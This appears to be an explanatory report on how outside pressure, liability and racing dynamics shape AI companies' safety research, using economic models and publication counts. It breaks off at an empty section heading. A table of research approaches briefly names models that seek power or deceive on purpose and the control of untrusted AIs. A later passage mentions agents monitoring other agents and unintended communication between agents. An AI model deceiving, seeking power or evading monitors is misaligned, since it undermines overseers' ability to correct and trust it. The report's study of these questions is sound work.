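# How outside pressure shapes companies' research on safer AI

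## What a research agenda is and how to tell whether pressure changed it

Companies produced over 90% of the notable artificial intelligence (AI) models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index. What these companies choose to study therefore determines much of what anyone learns about making AI safe. Governments can influence that choice by passing rules, injured people by suing, and journalists and campaigners by publishing what they find. Carmakers, chemical companies and makers of medical devices have faced such pressure for decades, while AI companies have only recently begun to face it. Pressure may lead a company to look for safer ways of building its technology, or only to hire more lawyers. Telling these responses apart requires careful definitions and measurement.

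A company's research agenda is the set of questions to which it assigns its researchers, money and computing power. Safety research is research meant to stop a product from causing harm, whether or not it also makes the product sell better. An alternative development path is a different way of building the technology that is meant to be safer but usually performs worse, costs more or takes longer. For example, a company that makes electric room heaters with a glowing element might design a switch that cuts the current when the heater tips over, which is safety research on the existing product. It might instead take an alternative development path and develop an oil-filled radiator, which is less likely to set a curtain alight but takes longer to warm the room. The nearest equivalent in AI is what *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) calls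 "safety by design", which means new approaches to building intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways.

External pressure is regulation, litigation or public scrutiny that makes unsafe choices more damaging to a company. For a heater manufacturer, regulation could be a law banning the sale of heaters without a tip-over switch, litigation could be a lawsuit by a family whose house burned down because of a heater, and public scrutiny could be a consumer magazine's ranking of heaters it tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a form of public scrutiny that grades AI companies on safety. The three kinds of pressure often occur together, because lawsuits attract news coverage and coverage prompts legislators to act, so it can be hard to tell which one changed a company's behavior.

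### Safety research that also sells

Some safety research has commercial value because it also improves the product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but it also makes chatbots more helpful to customers and is partly why they follow instructions as well as they do. Other safety research mainly protects people who never bought the product. "Unlearning", for example, deliberately makes a model less capable at some dangerous tasks. If a chatbot cannot help to design a pathogen, most of the benefit goes to the people whom the pathogen would have infected, and little goes to the customer.

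A company has reason to improve instruction-following even without pressure from regulators, so growth in that work is weak evidence that pressure had an effect. Growth in unlearning research would be better evidence, though not conclusive, because a reputation for safety also helps a company attract customers and staff.

The overlap between safety and usefulness is large enough to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) condensed the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capabilities score per model. It then checked whether models with high capabilities scores also did well on tests that the field treats as measures of safety. Two common tests of "alignment with human preferences", which reward the answers that people like best, had correlations of 79% and 62% with the capabilities score. Ordinary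 capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so these two alignment tests added little information beyond what a test of general ability would provide. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a high correlation does not make the underlying research worthless, but it does mean that a company can improve its score on such a test without spending anything extra on safety.

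### Four measures of an agenda

Most outsiders never see how a company divides up its research, so they study indirect evidence, usually patents, papers, staff and computing power.

Patents carry dates, patent offices sort them into technical classes, and the records go back a long way, which is why the studies of lawsuits over medical devices rely on them. But they cover only part of what companies invent. Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* reviews surveys in which manufacturers report patenting about half of their new products and a third of their new processes. Many patents are also worth very little. Owners let almost 60% of the patents that the US patent office granted in 1994 lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. Companies also differ widely in how many patents they take out per dollar of research, and size and industry together explain only about 14% of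 that variation.

A raw comparison of two companies' patent counts is therefore close to useless. Clancy corrects for this by comparing each company with its own long-run average, which removes the company's fixed habits, and with the average of all companies in the same year, which removes changes in law that affect everyone. With such corrections, patents are a fairly reliable measure. In 37 of Clancy's own reviews that used both patent and non-patent evidence, the two basically agreed about 85% of the time. Patents may be less reliable for AI than for most fields, because AI companies can instead use secrecy, quick market launch and product complexity, which ECOOM, a Flemish centre that monitors research and development, lists as substitutes for patenting.

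Counting papers is the most common way to measure research agendas in AI, and the count depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers from three companies over two and a half years. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also included research on what happens once a product is in use. They used a language model to help sort the papers and found 383 from five companies over five years. Technical problems can also affect the counts. An early count by Delaney and colleagues missed relevant papers because of a bug in their code, and the publication database that Strauss and colleagues used contained nothing from Anthropic, so they had to collect that company's work from its website.

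A more serious problem with papers is that companies choose what to publish, and AI companies publish little of their work on capabilities. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. These choices can change the figures even when the research hasn't changed. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 180 others in a year, so that safety makes up 10% of its output. If it then stops publishing half of the others to keep rivals from reading them, the safety share rises to 18%.

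Secrecy can also make safety's share of a company's research look smaller than it is. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, reports that the leading companies keep some safety research internal too. Its best guess is that most of this has mundane causes, such as the time it takes to write up a result properly. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether a company's list of papers overstates or understates the share of its research that goes to safety.

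Staff counts come closer to the actual budget, but companies seldom publish them by research topic. Olson (2026) had to use a self-described "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Job advertisements are public, and Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. They caution that open roles are not current employees. Twenty advertisements might be for a large team that is growing or one that does not exist yet, and a single advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

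Headcounts have also become less informative because AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its computing power for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Two safety teams of fifty people have the same headcount even if only one of them has thousands of AI agents.

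That leaves computing power, or compute, which is expensive and scarce enough that how a company allocates it reveals a good deal about its priorities. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs, which produce the models that the public sees. Estimating a company's research from the size of its released models therefore misses most of the experiments. Company accounts do not help much either. Epoch AI could break down spending for only three AI companies, and the categories were research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

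Companies could publish the split themselves, and Anthropic began doing so in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and gives Anthropic's own figures. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the same July week. Outsiders could not have found this out themselves, but the figure is one company's estimate for eight days, and it depends on what the company counts as safety.

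Two proposals from November 2026 aim to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities. Both need a definition of capabilities work that is reliable even when companies have an incentive to relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification and prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose. They argue that the logs alone would not be robust enough, but that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to game the system. That error is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

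Inviting an outside examiner solves only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

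### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect measure would show only that an agenda changed. Suppose that a court holds heater manufacturers liable for house fires, and that patents on heater safety then rise from 20 a year to 50. The ruling may be the cause, but the sensors inside tip-over switches may also have become cheaper in the same years, or the whole industry may have been growing and patenting more of everything. The effect of the ruling is the difference between what the companies did and what they would have done without it. The counterfactual problem is that nobody can observe what they would have done.

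Economists often deal with this problem by finding a similar group that the event did not affect. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with a famous study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger of how a higher minimum wage affected jobs. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants there in February and November of that year, and did the same for neighbouring Pennsylvania. They used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

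The name of the method, difference-in-differences, describes the arithmetic. For the heaters, a suitable comparison might be patents on electric fans, which use similar parts but rarely start fires. With invented numbers:

| Patents per year | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters (exposed to the ruling) | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Fans (comparison) | 40 | 50 | +10 |

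Fan patents, which the ruling didn't cover, rose by 10. Assuming heater patents would also have risen by 10 without the ruling, they would have reached 30. They reached 50, so the estimated effect of the ruling is 20 patents a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 30.

Everything rests on that "if". Statisticians call it the parallel trends assumption: without the event, the exposed group would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives a formal version, which in slightly adapted notation reads

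E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | exposed] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | comparison]

Y₀(0) and Y₁(0) are what the outcome would be before and after the event if the event never happened, and E is the average. Nobody can observe Y₁(0) for the exposed group, so no data can prove the assumption. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) explains that researchers can partially assess it by looking at earlier years. The comparison is more believable if heater and fan patents rose at the same pace for a decade before the ruling. If heater patents were already rising faster, some of the 20 comes from that earlier trend.

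Fan patents rose by 10, which is also a rise of a quarter. The estimated effect of 20 comes from assuming that heater patents would otherwise have risen by 10 too. If we assume instead that they would have risen by a quarter, they would have reached 25, and the estimated effect would be 25. The table is consistent with both assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the industry.

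The method also requires that nobody reacts in advance. Suppose the lawsuit ran for years, and 8 of the 20 early heater patents came from companies preparing for a bad verdict. Without that preparation, the companies would have started at 12 patents and reached 22 on their own, so the true effect was 28. A study that ignored the preparation would report 20 and understate the effect of the pressure.

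### Why AI is a hard case

The method works best with many companies, some exposed to the pressure and others not. But only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most large events affect all of these frontier companies at once. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which the heads of frontier companies increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. The episode affected every frontier company, so none could serve as the unexposed comparison, as Pennsylvania did. The companies also created some of the pressure, so it is hard to treat it as external.

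Events that hit a single company are more promising, but their effects spread to other companies. Rivals read the same court filings and may change their plans too. If they do, the comparison group changes along with the exposed company, and the estimated effect is too small. Researchers also take their ideas with them when they change employers. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures in Fortune. The companies also coordinate openly. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a joint plan for a body that would set safety standards without government oversight.

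One way around this is to compare topics within a company, for instance research on a harm that features in lawsuits against research on one that does not. But the same people can work on both. If the heater company had moved engineers from fans to heaters, fan patents might have ended up at 50 instead of 55. The normal rise would then be 15, and the effect of the ruling would be 15 rather than the 20 in the table. AI companies can reassign staff and compute between projects quickly, so this error could be large. For most of what has happened in AI so far, the available evidence is more limited: whether a company began a line of work soon after an event, whether it had already announced that work, and the reason given in its own documents and by its staff.

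## How much safety research a company has reason to fund on its own

A company has some reason to study the dangers of its product even if no regulator or journalist is watching, because accidents cost it money. The strength of that incentive depends largely on the share of harm borne, the fraction of the product's damage that the company pays for through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. A simple model shows how safety spending changes with that share.

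Suppose that a company's heaters will cause $400 million of fire damage if it does no safety research, and that research reduces the damage with diminishing returns. In millions of dollars, the expected harm is

H(s) = 400 e^(−s/50)

where s is safety spending. Every additional $50 million removes about 63% of the harm that is left. If the company bears a share a of the harm, it chooses s to make its total cost, s + a × H(s), as small as possible.

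The first dollar of research prevents $8 of damage (400 divided by 50), which saves the company 8a dollars. If a is 0.125 or less, the saving is no more than the dollar it cost, and the company spends nothing. If a is larger, the company keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar. That happens when 8a × e^(−s/50) = 1, which gives

s = 50 ln(8a)

| Share of harm borne (a) | Safety spending ($ million) | Remaining harm ($ million) | Part of that harm the company pays ($ million) |
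|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.25 | about 35 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | about 104 | 50 | 50 |

A new fine that raises the share from 2% to 12% changes nothing, because the company is still below the threshold. Above the threshold, each doubling of the share adds about $35 million of research and halves the remaining harm. The company's bills for fire damage, in the last column, are the same in every row, so nobody could tell from them how dangerous its heaters are.

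The model assumes that the company knows how much harm each dollar spent on safety prevents. A heater manufacturer can estimate this from years of fire statistics, but an AI company mostly can't. The model also leaves out that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, it can pay for at most 10% of the damage, however strict the law is.

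### When a safer path pays

Choosing between two ways of building a product is a different decision from choosing how much to spend on one of them. Suppose that heaters with a glowing element earn the company $100 million and do $60 million of harm. Oil-filled radiators would earn $70 million and do $10 million of harm, and switching to them would cost $15 million. The company compares

100 − 60a (usual path) with 70 − 15 − 10a (alternative path)

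and switches only if a is greater than 0.9. Society as a whole counts all of the harm, so it gets 40 from the usual path and 45 from the alternative, and would gain from the switch. A company that bears a quarter of the harm spends $35 million on safety in the first model, but in the second it is nowhere near switching. Moderate pressure can thus produce a good deal of safety research on the existing product and no alternative development path at all.

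Delay makes the switch harder. If the company spends a few more years improving its usual heaters and their earnings rise to $103 million, the threshold rises to 0.96, although society would still gain slightly from the switch (45 against 43). Economists call this path dependence, meaning that companies tend to keep improving the technology they already know because past knowledge makes further progress on it cheaper. Patents in the car industry show this tendency. If an outside funder paid the $15 million switching cost, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

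Safety research on the existing product is sometimes a better choice than the alternative path. If a $5 million tip-over switch cut the harm from the usual heaters from $60 million to $40 million, society would get $55 million from keeping them, more than it would get from the alternative.

### What strengthens and weakens the incentive

According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay about funding AI safety, safety research attracts customers by improving an AI company's product, strengthens its brand, and helps it avoid the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. The fear of regulation can therefore raise spending on safety research before any rule exists.

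Several features of AI, however, reduce a company's reason to fund safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are difficult to trace to their source. Many of the harms also fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a person, for example, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the company doesn't pay for. Courts might make the company pay for some of this harm, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organization that deployed it and the user. Outsiders also lack much of the information about a company's risk management that they would need to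 show which design choice caused the harm.

Copying also weakens a company's incentive to fund safety research. If a company finds a cheap way to stop its model from helping with pathogens and publishes it, rivals can use the method without paying for the research. Companies can also learn from one another's accidents. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technology deciding when to release it. Each may hold back in the hope that the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

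The ideal share of the harm for a company to bear is 100% in the first model, where the company will sell the heaters anyway and decides only how much to spend on safety. The ideal share can be lower when the company decides whether to release a product now or later, because a company that bears all of the harm but collects only some of the benefit will be too cautious. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's timing matches what is best for society only if two ratios are equal: the harm it doesn't pay for divided by the harm it pays for, and the benefit to consumers divided by its own profit. If consumers gain $60 million from a product and the company earns $20 million, the second ratio is 3, so the company should pay for a quarter of the harm.

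### Races between developers

When several companies compete to reach a breakthrough first, safety work takes time as well as money, and the delay may let a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skimping on safety. Teams also feel some enmity e toward one another, ranging from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

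A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, these two effects balance when every team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Knowledge makes the outcome worse. If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the formulas give a disaster probability of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

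Extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team with no need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested directing research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains a team little. In their model, this can reduce the danger even if the teams remain as hostile as before.

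A company that stands to lose everything in an AI disaster can still have little reason to slow down if its rivals would cause the disaster anyway. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result for a two-player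 race, in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out when each player compares its options.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of companies bearing too little of the harm they cause from the effect of their competing for a prize. In its model, three AI companies each decide how much computing power to put into capabilities research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and whoever is ahead is more likely to win the market. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The probability of catastrophe under different conditions is as follows.

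| Condition in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The companies race | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all of the danger it adds | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the danger, but speed wins no prize | 12% |
| One common limit that maximizes their joint profit | 6% |

Making each company bear the full danger lowers the risk a lot, but still leaves it more than five times as high as a common limit would. These figures illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The prize matters less if the danger is smaller. It accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common limit in the 75% scenario, and for 44% in a scenario that starts from 25%. Both shares are averages over the two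 orders in which the two causes can be removed.

The same model suggests that companies may offset part of the benefit of a safety requirement. When Gan raised every company's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies responded by increasing capabilities research from 50% to 75%, using computing power taken from customer services. The risk fell only to about 54%. A regulator who looked only at the safety budget, which grew fivefold, might expect a larger drop in risk.

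Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they advance their capabilities, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. If either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Among the stable outcomes the paper mainly studies, only a race is possible when the risk is low, and only mutual restraint when it is high. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build up a lead before its rival reacts.

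Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowledge increases the danger, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never get to respond to each other. They can use information only to judge how much risk it takes to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can speed up as soon as it sees the other do so, and this threat makes slowing down safe. AI companies are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they release models often and watch each other closely, although much of their progress happens internally.

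Researchers also disagree about whether one cautious company helps. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already have. Even a large commitment by one company achieves much less in that model than a rule for all companies.

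Evidence from real people is scarcer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They took account of their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An experimental game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that companies trying to catch up may be under the most pressure to cut safety research.

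### Who invests when one company builds on another's model

Many businesses use AI by building on a model that another company trained. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who would pay to make such a model safer. In the paper's scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge them more for a safer model.

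Tsoy measures safety training by the number of data points that go into it. If the provider uses n and a firm adds k, the avoidable accident costs on each unit that the firm sells are

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where b is the size of these costs and β is how quickly they fall with training. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data help a travel agency less than the agency's own data do.

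Each firm has a target for total safety training and supplies whatever the provider has not. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. Competition pushes the target above the level that would maximize the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from other firms. Its gain is therefore larger than the industry's. However, additional competitors also reduce each firm's profits, which lowers the target.

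The provider may invest too little because its training helps every firm at once, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. That part depends on its bargaining power φ, which is 1 if it captures the whole gain from a deal and 0 if it captures none. If the firms pay a flat subscription and do at least some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would be best for the industry. When φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount.

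In this case the firms make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are no less safe, but each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once. The chatbots become less safe than the industry would want if the firms do no training of their own and the provider has little bargaining power.

Tsoy then compares several ways in which a government could intervene, assuming that it can enforce its rules perfectly.

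| Intervention | Effect on safety training in Tsoy's model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if the firms already meet it; otherwise the firms do more, and the provider does at least as much as before | Firms may stop using the model if the level is too high |
| Minimum training by the provider, checked by audits | The provider does more and the firms may do less, but the total does not fall | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too high |
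| Higher fines for accidents | Total rises | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Total rises if the money goes to the firms while they are investing, and otherwise to the provider | Public cost |
| Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider | None | The provider passes the cost on through higher fees |

The last row matters for the debate about who should be liable for AI. Moving a fixed amount of liability from one company to another has no effect in this model, because the two renegotiate the price. Adding new liability can raise investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce investment.

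In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a theoretical model to study safety rules that cover only the downstream company, which builds a product on another company's AI model. They find that a minimum at or below the safety level the two companies would have reached anyway can make the product less safe. One of the three explains in Fast Company Middle East (*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*) that the model provider expects the downstream company to do the required work, and may cut its own effort by more than the downstream company adds. In the theoretical model, suitable requirements for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, since each knows that the other must contribute.

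In Tsoy's model, a minimum that low has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not directly modeling competition between downstream firms. Neither model comes with data that would settle the disagreement, but a requirement for both levels avoids the backfiring effect in Laufer and colleagues' model and does not reduce safety in Tsoy's.

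Tsoy's results apply to everyday accidents such as bad advice or offensive answers, and explicitly leave out catastrophic risks. The firms in the model invest because accidents cost them money. If a chatbot helped someone cause an epidemic, most of the damage would fall on people who had no dealings with either company, so the firms would take little account of it when setting their target.

### Whether outside money adds anything

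Foundations and governments also pay for AI safety research, but the essay on equilibrium argues that much of this money may only replace what companies would have spent. A company funds safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for work the company would have done anyway, the company reaches that point sooner and spends less of its own money.

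In the first model, a company that bears a quarter of the harm spends $35 million on safety research. If a donor pays for $20 million of the same research, the company cuts its own spending to $15 million and the remaining harm is still $200 million. If the donor pays for $50 million, the company stops spending, and the total rises by only $15 million. Pressure that doubled the company's share of the harm would instead raise its research spending to about $69 million and cut the remaining harm to $100 million.

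Safety research is also harder to justify when it competes with capabilities research for money. Suppose that the company has more good projects than it can fund, and that capabilities research returns $3 for every dollar. It will then fund safety only until the last dollar saves it $3, rather than $1. Even a company that bears all of the harm would spend about $49 million, less than half of the $104 million in the first model, and one that bears a quarter of the harm would spend nothing. A boom in AI that raises the return on capabilities research can therefore reduce safety research even if the law and the danger stay the same.

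The argument is strongest for research that a company could easily do itself, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. It is weaker for research that needs scarce specialists or takes years, because a company can't quickly shift those people to other work. It does not apply to research no company would fund. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes an exception for more ambitious approaches to safety and for policy advocacy, which can change the incentives. Early work on an alternative development path would also be an exception, as long as companies are far from switching to it.

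One reply is that some founders and employees want to prevent harm for its own sake, and the essay accepts that some companies may do so. In the first model, such a company would act as if it bore a larger share of the harm than it does. If it bears 5% but cares about the rest enough to add another 20 percentage points, it spends $35 million, the same as a purely commercial company that bears 25%. We therefore can't infer a company's motive from the size of its safety budget. Employees' concern about harm can also give a company a commercial motive, if it has to fund safety research to keep people who would otherwise leave.

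A company that cuts its safety spending when a donor steps in isn't necessarily acting on commercial motives, because a founder who cares about the total harm would also see less need to pay for a problem that someone else is already solving. But a company that cares about safety for its own sake would tend to move the saved money to another safety problem, while a commercial one would put it wherever the return is highest, which at present is often capabilities.

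A better test of a company's motives is whether it studies harms that nobody could trace to it. A purely commercial company has no reason to study them unless it expects publicity or new rules, while one with other motives may spend a good deal. If a company also keeps paying for safety when the commercial cost rises, for example because a rival overtakes it or a safer method makes its best-selling model worse, profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

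## What AI companies research now, and who pays for other ways of building AI

Published papers give the longest record of what AI companies research. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 383 company papers and 795 university papers were about safety and reliability. A table in the study lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers as "all generative AI", but these figures add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers are counted separately. On that reading, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities'. The shares are 16% and 12% if each institution gets credit only for its own authors' part of a paper.

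Companies published at least as large a share of safety work as universities, though on different topics. Most company safety papers were about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. To find work on problems that arise once people use a product, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas, including medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The keywords matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and no paper in either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

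That 4% is a rough figure. The medical keywords were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper on wrong diagnoses. But many of the papers it did find have little to do with safety, and only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. Companies may also do work they don't publish. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, though AI products use both widely.

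The keyword counts also fit the idea that companies study the harms that drive customers away. Universities wrote more than twice as many papers as companies overall, but only slightly more on accuracy (28 to 24), which covers invented facts and coding errors. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, universities published 53 papers and companies 8, a wide gap even though the counts are small.

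### Which kinds of safety research companies choose

Delaney and colleagues covered a shorter period and a narrower subject, technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, and added two approaches that only outside researchers had worked on.

| Approach | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 |
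|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgments | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness: good behavior even on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies: whether models try to gain power, and how to stop them | 3 |
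| Honest AI: models that report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design: new kinds of intrinsically safe systems | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms: simple models that deceive on purpose, for testing remedies | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs: limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 |

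Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback rates well because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult anyone. But some methods in that category benefit companies less. In "debate", for example, two copies of a model argue and a person judges which is right. The method is meant for future models whose work people can't check unaided, so it does little for a company's reputation today.

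They expected companies' incentives to remain weak for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without money from governments, donors or universities. They did not list controlling untrusted AIs, even though companies had published nothing on it. It has since become ordinary practice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that it is now typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The forecast for multi-agent safety has been less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest model, has a section on unintended communication between agents.

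Some of the differences in the table come from what is safe to publish. Interpretability papers reveal little sensitive information, while a robustness paper can show attackers how to get around a defense.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to track how much of each company's research was about safety over time. Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety or other research. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise in the data, given the company's reputation.

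Readers soon found problems with the count. One pointed out that it had missed the many Anthropic safety posts that appear only on a separate alignment site, and Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version. Another objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. The same reader thought no count of publications could show how the companies divide their work on language models, because they keep so much of it secret.

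Safety research has grown in the field as a whole. At the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which hasn't taken place yet. A language model made this count too, using titles and abstracts, and it didn't clearly separate safety from related topics such as fairness.

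Frontier AI companies account for only a small part of that growth. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from those eight years, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together that is at most about a tenth, since some papers may involve more than one of the companies. Conference papers don't include research that companies post only on their own websites, so the real share is probably higher. Authors thanked one outside philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, in 120 papers, and no other in more than 10.

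### Staff, job advertisements and computing power

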